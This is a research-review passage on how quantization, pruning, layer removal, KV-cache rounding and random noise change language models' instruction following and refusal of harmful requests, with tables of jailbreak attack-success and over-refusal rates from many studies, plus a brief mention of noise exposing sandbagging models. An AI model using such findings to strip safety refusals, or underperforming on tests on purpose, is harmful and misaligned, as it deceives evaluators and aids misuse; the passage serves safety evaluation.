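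A smaller experiment by von Rad and colleagues seems to contradict this. They removed 9.6% of Llama's weights from only one part of the model at a time: the attention blocks, the MLP blocks, the first half of the layers or the second half. Llama kept 93–97% of its knowledge score but only 27–40% of its instruction-following score. Removing about a tenth of the weights harmed instruction following more than removing half did in the main experiment. That is hard to explain unless the pruning procedures differed in some important way, so this experiment is weak evidence that instruction following is fragile.

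### The hidden chat format

Chat models also depend on marker tokens that users don't normally see. Software adds these to each message to show who is speaking and where the turn ends, and the model is post-trained on messages in this format. *The Price of Format* (2025), which didn't study damage, found that using the same format as in training was crucial for IFEval and GSM8K but made little difference to MMLU. If compression disturbed a model's handling of the markers, it could lower instruction-following and maths scores while leaving multiple-choice scores almost intact. That pattern would resemble some of the results in the table, but this explanation is only a conjecture.

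*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) offers limited evidence that quantization can affect special tokens. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B could no longer produce 264 of the tokens in its vocabulary, and 235 of these were reserved special tokens. None of the 264 appeared in the test text, so an ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to reveal the loss. But reserved tokens are mostly spares, so the copy could still have the markers it needs for normal conversation.

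Calibration text could also affect the chat format. Wang and Bagci calibrated their compression methods on web pages, which lack the role markers of a chat format. *SAGE* (2026), a 2-bit method, calibrates on conversations in each model's chat format, including role markers and examples of tool use. This ought to help preserve the format.

### Understanding the request

Quantized models can still respond to different instructions in a prompt. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested a large Qwen2.5 model with plain instructions, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts that combined several attempts at an answer. The more elaborate methods improved results at every level of quantization tested, so the model evidently still acted on the request to reason first.

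A model can sometimes follow a formal instruction after losing the relevant knowledge. Singh and colleagues found that small models at about 2.6 bits per weight could still include a required rare word in their writing when they could no longer define it. In three other 2-bit copies, both abilities fell by more than 97%. One of those copies produced only runs of digits and fragments of mixed scripts, so it could no longer follow instructions at all.

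The early failures are therefore mostly failures to reproduce an exact form, and strict scoring makes them look like a broader loss of ability. There is little evidence that mild compression damages instruction following before other abilities, although heavy pruning can badly reduce it. The distinction also matters for safety tests. Wang and Bagci, reviewing earlier studies, note that Hong and colleagues attributed a collapse in 3-bit GPTQ models' trustworthiness scores to lost instruction following.

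## Do refusals fail before task skill when a model is compressed?

Refusals fail before task skill in some of the compressed models that researchers have tested, but not in most. Some 4-bit copies comply with most of the harmful requests that the original model declined, yet seem to write just as well. Others refuse as often as the original, or slightly more often.

To show that refusal fails first, a study has to test refusal and task skill in the same compressed model and find that refusal fell while skill held. Many safety audits measure refusal carefully but skill loosely or not at all. If the model has also become worse at maths and coding, the drop in refusals may just be part of the general damage.

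### Refusals that disappeared while text quality held

The best evidence that refusals can fail before task skill comes from Kadadekar's comparison of 51 versions of six small models. The models came from four families and had about 1 to 7 billion weights. Forty versions were GGUF files, ranging from 16 bits per weight down to Q2_K, and the other 11 were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. Kadadekar measured refusal on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text resembled a reference text. One of these quality measures, BERTScore, compares meanings as well as exact words.

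Kadadekar then looked for copies whose quality had dropped by no more than 2 points while refusal had fallen by at least 10. Nine copies met that description, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points, and seven of them were AWQ or GPTQ copies. Two of the nine show the range:

| Copy | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
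| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

A developer who checked only text quality would have approved both. Changes in the quality scores across formats also didn't consistently indicate changes in refusal. BERTScore and refusal tended to rise and fall together in three of the models and to move in opposite directions in the other three.

However, the result shows only that refusal can fail before text quality, which is a weaker finding than refusal failing before recall or reasoning. A model can produce text that resembles the reference and still get sums wrong. Rounding a model's weights is also unlikely to have made it much better at anything, so a gain of 8.5 points probably reflects a change of style. Kadadekar tested capability separately with two exam benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, but didn't use them to select the nine copies. In two further copies, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and refusal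 collapsed together.

The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. By the AI judge's labels, the largest changes were 57 points among the AWQ copies and 51 among the GPTQ copies, somewhat smaller than by the direct counts in the table. Among the 3-bit GGUF copies, no change was above 8.2 points. The only 3-bit copy among the nine lost 13.6 points by the direct count, so it would miss the 10-point threshold by the judge's labels. Kadadekar reports that relabelling with a second AI judge changed none of the classifications, but no human checked the labels.

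Other studies report that safety can fall without an obvious loss of quality. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* that a quantized model can have low perplexity and still be much less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with, while sampling text with more randomness than usual. With AWQ at 4 bits, attack success rose from 29.8% to 42.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 9.4% to 17.9% for Gemma-7B.

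The 8-bit copies in *Q-resafe* did almost as badly, at 39.1% and 15.1%, which is odd because 8-bit rounding usually changes a model very little. The random sampling may have magnified small differences, or the copies may have differed from the originals in some other way. *Q-resafe* also reports that quantization-aware training weakened safety while reducing usefulness by less than 2%. That comes closer to showing that refusals fail first, but the 2% figure applies to that method and doesn't measure how much skill the AWQ copies lost.

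### 4-bit copies that kept refusing

Kadadekar's results also count against a general rule. In GGUF copies at 4 bits and above, including Q4_K_M, Ollama's default for several models, refusal rates as scored by the judge changed by at most 2.7 points in any model. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks, so this format isn't safe for every model.

Earlier work had suggested that quantization could be fairly harmless. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three leading models of the time, tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, and found that quantization did better than pruning.

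In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had people rate the models' replies, which is unusual. They wrote a filter to find 1,067 questions that a careful model would often decline, then gave them to Llama-3.1-8B and several altered copies. Five linguists sorted the replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error (gibberish and endless repetition). Of the original model's replies, 90.6% were safe and 7.4% were unsafe. For a 4-bit copy made with QUIK, a method that leaves the most important weights unrounded, 90.8% were safe and 7.8% were unsafe.

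A 2-bit copy did worse because it both complied more and made more errors. Safe replies fell by 11.8 points, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 and errors by 5.6, so errors accounted for about half of the drop.

Kharinaev and colleagues also used an AI judge to compare four compression methods on two models. AWQ and QUIK round weights one at a time. QUIP# and AQLM replace each group of weights with the closest entries from a stored list. The table shows the share of safe replies and the accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about topics such as ethics, health and privacy.

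| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B, SafetyBench | Mistral-7B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 73.9% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 72.5% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 63.3% | 79.5% | 65.9% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 54.7% | 70.1% | 60.6% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 59.8% | 77.9% | 65.9% |

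Llama's SafetyBench score often fell further than its share of safe replies. With AQLM, it lost 14.1 points on the test and 4.1 in safe replies, so a form of task skill failed first in that case. Mistral lost 2.8 points on the test and 6.9 in safe replies, but these losses may be proportionally equal, because the multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. If guessing earned a third of the marks, Mistral would have lost about 8% of its score above chance, the same share as for its safe replies.

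Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found little general harm from rounding in a larger comparison. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and six AI models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In the more vulnerable models, random sampling was a bigger problem than rounding because it made their decisions much less consistent.

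*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports small changes. On a set of English jailbreak prompts (requests written to get past a model's refusals), Gemma-7B's share of safe replies rose from 92.9% to 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. The standard deviations were as high as 3.5 points, so most of these differences could be chance, and all are much smaller than the losses in Kadadekar's worst copies.

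### Refusal and accuracy in very small models

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) made the most careful attempt to correct refusal counts, in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They compared eight models, each with fewer than 2 billion weights, at 16 bits, 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration text. They gave each version the 520 AdvBench requests.

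The replies fell into four groups, depending on whether a phrase detector found a refusal and whether a safety classifier found harm. Two people labelled a sample of 90 replies. Abbas and colleagues used the share of true refusals in each group's sample to estimate the refusal rate for all replies. By this estimate, 4-bit rounding lowered refusal from 63.6% to 60.0% and raised harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6%. With the phrase detector alone, the measured fall in refusal was larger, at 4.7 points.

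This correction assumes that people would label the same share of each group's replies as harmful before and after rounding. If that share were 2.6 points lower in each group at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear. The human sample was too small to rule out such a drop.

Models also varied widely around this average. By the phrase detector, refusal fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but by less than one point in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The outcome changed on 28.1% of prompts for SmolLM2-1.7B, so it must have stopped refusing about 23% of all prompts and started refusing about 5%. At 8 bits, the same model refused 10.2 points more often than the original, so refusals did not simply decrease as compression increased.

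After 4-bit rounding, three models became significantly less accurate on HaluEval, a test of choosing a correct answer over an invented one, without losing a significant number of refusals. Four other models lost a significant number of refusals, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. This looks like good evidence that accuracy on HaluEval and refusal can fail separately.

But the accuracy results depend on how answers are scored. SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy rose 9.8 points when scored by each answer's average log-probability per token, and 0.8 points when scored by total log-probability. It fell 13.6 points when the model had to choose a lettered option. So SmolLM2-1.7B, which lost the most refusals, may or may not have lost task skill too.

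### Over-refusal and incoherent replies

Abbas and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The overall rate across the eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, but it changed a lot in individual models, rising by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and falling by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Rounding made Qwen2.5-1.5B much more willing to answer, as its responses to harmless prompts show. Its refusal rate on AdvBench requests barely changed, falling from 99.8% to about 99%. Those requests are so plainly harmful that a more willing model can still refuse nearly all of them. Kaya likewise found shifts in both directions on harmless prompts, and found that a general loss of ability didn't explain the changes in refusal.

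Another problem is that a judge may count incoherent replies as help. In Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), *Jagged Robustness*, a 4-bit integer copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 77.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 56.7% for the original. But the researchers classed 42% of the copy's replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive. Since these percentages add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth of the replies must have counted as both fulfilled and incoherent. Some may have helped before they started looping, but others may have been useless. The copy's score on a coding test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so this isn't a case of refusals failing before task skill.

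Agnihotri and colleagues found a smaller change in Qwen3-4B, which stayed coherent. The integer copy fulfilled 57 of 300 harmful requests, compared with 44 for the original and 33 for an AWQ copy. The integer copy's task skill fell by about as much as its refusal, with a loss of 4.4 points on MMLU and 8.3 on a set of ordinary user requests.

### Pruning

Light pruning sometimes makes a model harder to jailbreak. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang pruned three chat models with the Wanda method and tested them on 225 harmful tasks. Moderate pruning increased resistance to jailbreaks without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Models that were safer to begin with improved more, and Mistral, the least resistant of the three, hardly improved.

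*Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports the same pattern for both pruning and quantization. Removing 10–30% of the weights, or rounding them to as few as 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. This may be because many jailbreaks require a model to follow complicated instructions, which a slightly damaged model may fail to do even though it still recognizes a harmful request. If so, the added resistance comes partly from lost skill and needn't mean better judgement.

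Some pruning methods do more damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested dynamic pruning, which decides what to leave out as the model runs. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat decided correctly whether to refuse in only 57.5% of cases and wrongly accepted 35.3% of prompts. At the same ratio, a modified method designed to protect the parts of the model that matter for refusal raised correct decisions to 74.1% and lowered wrong acceptances to 21.6%, so some of the loss was avoidable.

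In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about pictures, on 420 harmful inputs. An AI judge classified each reply as a coherent refusal, an incoherent failure or coherent compliance. The last column excludes the incoherent replies.

| Version | Refused | Incoherent | Complied | Refusals among coherent replies |
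|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Refusal fell sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, by almost 10 percentage points, but compliance also fell, by about 8. Much of the change came from replies turning into gibberish. Among coherent replies, refusal declined more steadily, from 33% to 28%. The half-pruned model would seem the safest version if judged only by compliance, even though it refused least often.

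Elluru and colleagues didn't report the task accuracy of this model. They tested a smaller LLaVA model after removing half the weights from the parts that process images, and it lost 12–13% of its original accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures. In the larger model, the share of coherent replies that were refusals fell by 28% relative to its original level. This is weak evidence that refusal is more fragile than task skill, because the figures come from two different models and the larger one had clearly lost other abilities by that point.

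### Removing layers

Removing layers greatly reduces refusal, but by then other skills have usually collapsed. In the four small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%, while written maths and function calling were almost gone.

To account for over-refusal, they averaged the rate at which a model refused unsafe prompts with the rate at which it answered harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%, so they treated 50% as chance. After this correction, the models kept 29–64% of their original safety score. Of the six abilities tested, only instruction following ranked as more robust than safety on average across the four models.

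That ranking doesn't hold in every model. SmolLM2 kept 68% of its above-chance score on a knowledge exam but only 29% of its safety score. A model can therefore lose refusal before it loses the ability to recognize facts in a multiple-choice exam, but after it loses the ability to do written maths.

The refusal figures are also imperfect, because the researchers identified refusals by searching the start of each reply for stock phrases. A pruned model that wrote gibberish would count as not refusing, and they didn't check whether the replies without those phrases were harmful. Their method agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 240 replies, so it probably got the overall direction right.

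An averaged score can hide a major change in behaviour. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on data with no safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. Yet its score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, only fell from 73% to 72%. When the retraining data included refusals written by the original model, Qwen again refused too many harmless prompts.

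### Rounding stored activations

Refusal can also fail when the weights are untouched but the KV cache is rounded. As a model writes, it stores activations called keys and values in this cache, so that its attention blocks can use earlier tokens without processing them again. The cache gets very large in long conversations, so some software rounds it to save memory. Rounding it damages activations rather than weights, so these failures can't establish how weight damage affects refusal.

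Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 showed the opposite order with a 3-bit cache. Its perplexity rose sharply, to 31.0, but it complied with only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused.

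With a 2-bit cache, models could become more likely both to comply with unsafe requests and to refuse safe ones. Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

### Method, dose, family and size

The compression method can matter more than the number of bits. Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 0.4 points in NF4. In Kadadekar's tests of the same model, the rate changed by less than 3 points in Q4_K_M but fell by 62 points in AWQ and 68 in GPTQ. All four are 4-bit formats. Both studies used AdvBench requests but counted refusals differently.

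Most of the AWQ copies that Prasad and Pal tested were as safe as the originals or safer, so AWQ does not always damage refusal. The two sets of copies may have come from different makers, who used different calibration text and settings. Calibration on ordinary web pages might fail to preserve refusal, because web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining a request. Different serving software could also explain the results. Running both sets through the same software, with the same prompts and judge, would help to separate these explanations.

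Within one type of format, heavier compression generally does more harm. Among Kadadekar's GGUF copies, the largest judged change in refusal was 2.7 points at 4 bits, 8.2 at 3 bits and 16.4 for Q2_K. But the amount of compression at which refusal begins to fail varies between models, and so does the safest method. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, QUIK was the safest of the three 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral.

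How firmly a model refuses before compression probably matters too. If a model is only slightly more likely to refuse than comply, a small change can reverse its decision, just as damage more easily causes errors on questions the model answered correctly by a small margin. SmolLM3-3B fits this explanation, since it was both the least safe model in its study and the one that compression harmed most. But the refusal rate is a poor measure of this firmness because it counts narrow and confident refusals equally.

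Larger models often keep more of their refusals when compressed. In Kadadekar's tests with AWQ, the refusal rate fell 62 points for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 23 points for one with 3 billion. In the SmolLM2 family, however, losses grew with size, from 4.0 points at 135 million weights to 9.8 at 360 million and 18.5 at 1.7 billion. Most audits of weight compression test models much smaller than the largest open ones. The KV-cache results include a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, which withstood more rounding than its 7-billion-weight relative but still lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache.

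## Does random noise weaken refusal as compression does?

Strong random noise weakens refusal, but noise about as large as 4-bit rounding errors has no consistent effect. Kaya compared noise of this size with real rounding errors in two small models. The noise sometimes raised refusal and sometimes lowered it, with an average effect near zero. The rounding errors shifted refusal by 6 points in one model and 10 points in the other, in opposite directions. The size of a change to the weights therefore doesn't determine its effect on refusal.

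### Noise in activations and weights

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) tested models with random noise added to their activations. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step written reasoning stayed largely intact. This suggests that refusal is more fragile than reasoning, but the noise did not change the models' weights.

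Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested activation noise, weight noise and rounding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added noise of equal strength to every weight, and scaled activation noise to the spread of the activations it disturbed. They measured usefulness by perplexity and average accuracy on 11 standard tasks.

Attack success was measured in three ways. The HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request. Llama Guard 3, another classifier, checks whether the reply is unsafe. A phrase search counts any reply that doesn't open with a stock refusal as a successful attack.

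| Damage | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
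| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, level 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, level 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, level 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every kind of damage raised attack success, but rounding the weights raised it more than noise did at similar task accuracy. The model with weights rounded to 4 bits had almost the same task accuracy as the models with the weakest weight noise and the weakest activation noise. By the HarmBench classifier, rounding raised attack success by 10.3 points, while noise at this level raised it by a similar amount whether it was added to the weights (4.0 points) or the activations (3.5 points).

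Weight noise also didn't clearly break refusal before task skill. At the highest noise level, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't carry out fell from 89.3% to 83.3%, or 93% of its original value. Task accuracy fell to 88% of its original value, and that figure includes lucky guesses.

The three measures differ most when the damage is severe. Between the last two rows of the table, attack success rose by about 25 points according to Llama Guard and the phrase search but fell slightly according to HarmBench. Many of the replies probably neither refused nor helped. In an extreme case, Qwen2-7B's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232 with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The phrase search counted every reply as a successful attack, while the HarmBench classifier counted none.

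Rounding only the weights did not weaken refusal in Qwen2-7B. The HarmBench classifier judged 29.7% of attacks successful before rounding and 27.7% after, compared with 31.4% when the weakest noise was added to the weights. The unusual harm from rounding may therefore be specific to the Llama model, or even to that one 4-bit copy. Liu and colleagues don't give margins of error for any of these figures.

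### The region where refusals hold

An older experiment seems to show that refusal can withstand a fair amount of noise. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights along random directions:

damaged weights = W + α × d

Here W is the original weights and d is a random direction, scaled so that each layer's part of d has the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as that layer's weights. An α of 0.1 therefore changes every layer by a tenth of its norm, and a negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction.

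On 80 plainly harmful requests, refusal stayed almost constant while α was small, then collapsed. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin. It appeared in all four models, with a second set of requests, and with a classifier in place of the original phrase search. It was wider in a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model than in the 7-billion-weight version. The smaller model still wrote fluently at some values of α where refusal had failed, and became incoherent only when α was beyond about 0.4 in either direction.

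Peng and colleagues contrast this with task skill, which changed gradually. However, they measured task skill in only one model, along one direction, on three MMLU subjects, and in two of those subjects damaged copies did as well as the original or slightly better. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the basin idea to benchmark performance, so a flat region may not be unique to refusal. The width of the safety basin also depends on training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method of restoring safety gave Qwen2.5-7B a wider basin than ordinary fine-tuning did.

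A basin describes average behaviour along random directions, so it can hide large differences between the two sides of a single line. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with replies from Llama 2. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years but began to comply with a harmful request. At α = +0.25, it refused the harmful request but wrongly claimed that the spending question lacked information. These are single replies, but they show that moving the weights the same distance in opposite directions can damage different behaviours.

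Small changes to the weights can also make a model less compliant. Peng and colleagues tried six published jailbreak prompts on Llama 2, and four worked on the undamaged model. The prompts worked much less often on some slightly perturbed copies, probably because automated attacks had tailored them to the original model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) found that noise can also raise the test scores of models prompted or trained to underperform.

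Rounding to 4 bits is a fairly small change on this scale. Kaya found that it changed a typical matrix by about 9% of its norm, equivalent to an α of about 0.09. If rounding acted like a random direction, most models should still refuse plainly harmful requests afterwards. But rounding adds one particular set of errors to the weights, so the average over random directions may not apply to it.

### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

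Kaya measured how plain 4-bit rounding affects Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two tests. The forced-start test used 562 harmful requests. Each reply already began with a few compliant words, and the model had to continue it. In the free-start test, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

Kaya tried 200 jailbreak prompts first, then tested the apparent effects on 400 new ones. One of the effects shrank. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original on the first set, but only 3.8 points more often on the new set, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows the change in compliance rate, with the free-start results from the new prompts.

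| Model | Forced start | Free start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Two of these shifts were significant. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with a wide confidence interval of 6 to 33 points. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The model stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The 8-bit copies showed neither shift.

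Weaker refusal alone can't explain the effect of 4-bit rounding on Llama, because it could only raise compliance. The rounded copy also hadn't become better at recognizing harmful requests. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusal of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the copy had become more likely to refuse jailbreak-like wording whether or not the request was harmful.

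A broader kind of weakening could still produce both shifts. Damage might make Qwen worse at refusing and Llama worse at following a complicated jailbreak. Or any disturbance might push Qwen towards compliance and Llama towards refusal. In either case, other changes of the same size should have the same effect on the same model. To test this, Kaya built models with altered versions of the rounding error.

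### Rounding errors and matched noise

The rounding error E is the rounded weight minus the original weight, W. In the earlier rounding example, 0.23 became 0.20 and 0.04 became zero, so the errors were −0.03 and −0.04. Kaya's altered versions would change those two weights as follows, with invented numbers for the Gaussian noise:

| Version | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.23 | 0.04 |
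| Rounded, W + E | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mirror image, W − E | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled errors | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.278 | 0.026 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | 0.215 | 0.02 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | 0.17 | −0.04 |

The mirror image reverses the sign of every error. Shuffling moves the errors around within each group of 64 weights. The Gaussian version replaces them with random numbers, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount as in the rounded version. In this example, the rounded, mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions all have an error norm of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and differ only in the pattern and signs of their errors.

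For each of the two models whose behaviour had shifted, Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions, then ran them through the test that had shown the shift.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
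| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the random versions changed compliance by close to zero in both models. Real rounding shifted it by 5.8 points more than that average in Qwen and 9.1 points more in Llama, and both differences were clearly too large to be due to chance. General damage doesn't explain these differences. In Llama, the random versions reduced the probability of the original model's replies more than real rounding did, yet barely changed compliance on average.

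Reversing the errors (W − E instead of W + E) reversed the estimated shift, so the effect depends on the errors' sign as well as their size. Neither mirror image differed significantly from the undamaged model, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. From W − E to W + 2E, the shift was roughly linear, at +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen and −7.2 in Llama.

We would expect a nearly straight line if many small effects add up. For a small change, the effect on a decision is roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's error times the decision's sensitivity to that weight. Suppose a model's preference for refusing has a sensitivity of 2 to the first weight in the example and 1 to the second. Rounding then changes the preference by 2 × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.04) = −0.10, and the mirror image changes it by +0.10. Random errors can change the preference in either direction,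 so their effects tend to cancel out over many draws.

The half-size error in Llama lowered log-probability by only 0.005 per token, probably too little to show up in a perplexity check, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

### How specific the effect is

The evidence that a particular error caused the shift is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. All three shuffled versions made Llama less compliant, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Averaging the real copy and its mirror image also leaves a shift of −3.3 points that doesn't depend on the sign of the error. Kaya therefore estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift could be a general response to damage.

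Other compression methods complicate the result for Llama. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced its compliance by 16.0 points, even though the errors had little in common with those of plain rounding. GPTQ reduced it by 5.2 points. Llama may therefore tend to refuse more under rounding-like errors, an effect that Gaussian noise doesn't reproduce. One possible reason is that shuffling, unlike Gaussian noise, preserves the total error in each group of weights, but Kaya didn't test this.

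The tendency isn't universal, because AWQ and Q4_K_M did not significantly change Llama's behaviour. In Qwen, AWQ reproduced most of the shift from plain rounding, at +4.8 points, but Q4_K_M and MXFP4 did not. The Q4_K_M copy used 5 bits per weight, and a plainly rounded copy with the same number of bits shifted by 4.1 points. These differences help explain why audits of ordinary compressed copies disagree about refusal, even when they test the same model at a similar size.

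Kaya also looked for the cause inside the models, using the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose strength largely determines whether a model refuses. The real errors moved the activations towards compliance in Qwen and towards refusal in Llama, as expected, and the mirror images moved them the other way. But these shifts didn't reliably predict behaviour. In Qwen, one Gaussian version moved the activations almost as far towards compliance as real rounding did, without significantly raising compliance. With a free start, the real 4-bit copy moved them even further, but its compliance didn't rise.

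### Why noise studies disagree

Differences in noise strength explain some of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' Llama model, even the weakest weight noise raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4, a drop of 0.23 in log-probability per token. Kaya's Gaussian noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's log-probability by only 0.06 to 0.07 per token. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text, but Liu and colleagues probably applied much stronger noise. The random effects of weak noise may cancel out, while stronger noise may disrupt the computation in ways that mostly weaken refusal. This would also fit the sharp edge of Peng and colleagues' basin.

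The choice of prompts matters too, because weak refusals are the easiest to overturn. Peng and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, whereas Kaya chose settings in which the original models often complied. Kaya supports this explanation by citing Razan and Shivam (2026), who found that 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. They also found that predictions based on random weight noise underestimated how many decisions changed.

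Studies with only one noise draw can also mislead. The three Gaussian versions of Llama differed by more than six points, although each changed the weights by exactly the same amount. A study of only the first would have reported that noise weakens refusal, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 10.8 points. That interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between noise draws. Even six draws show the range only roughly.

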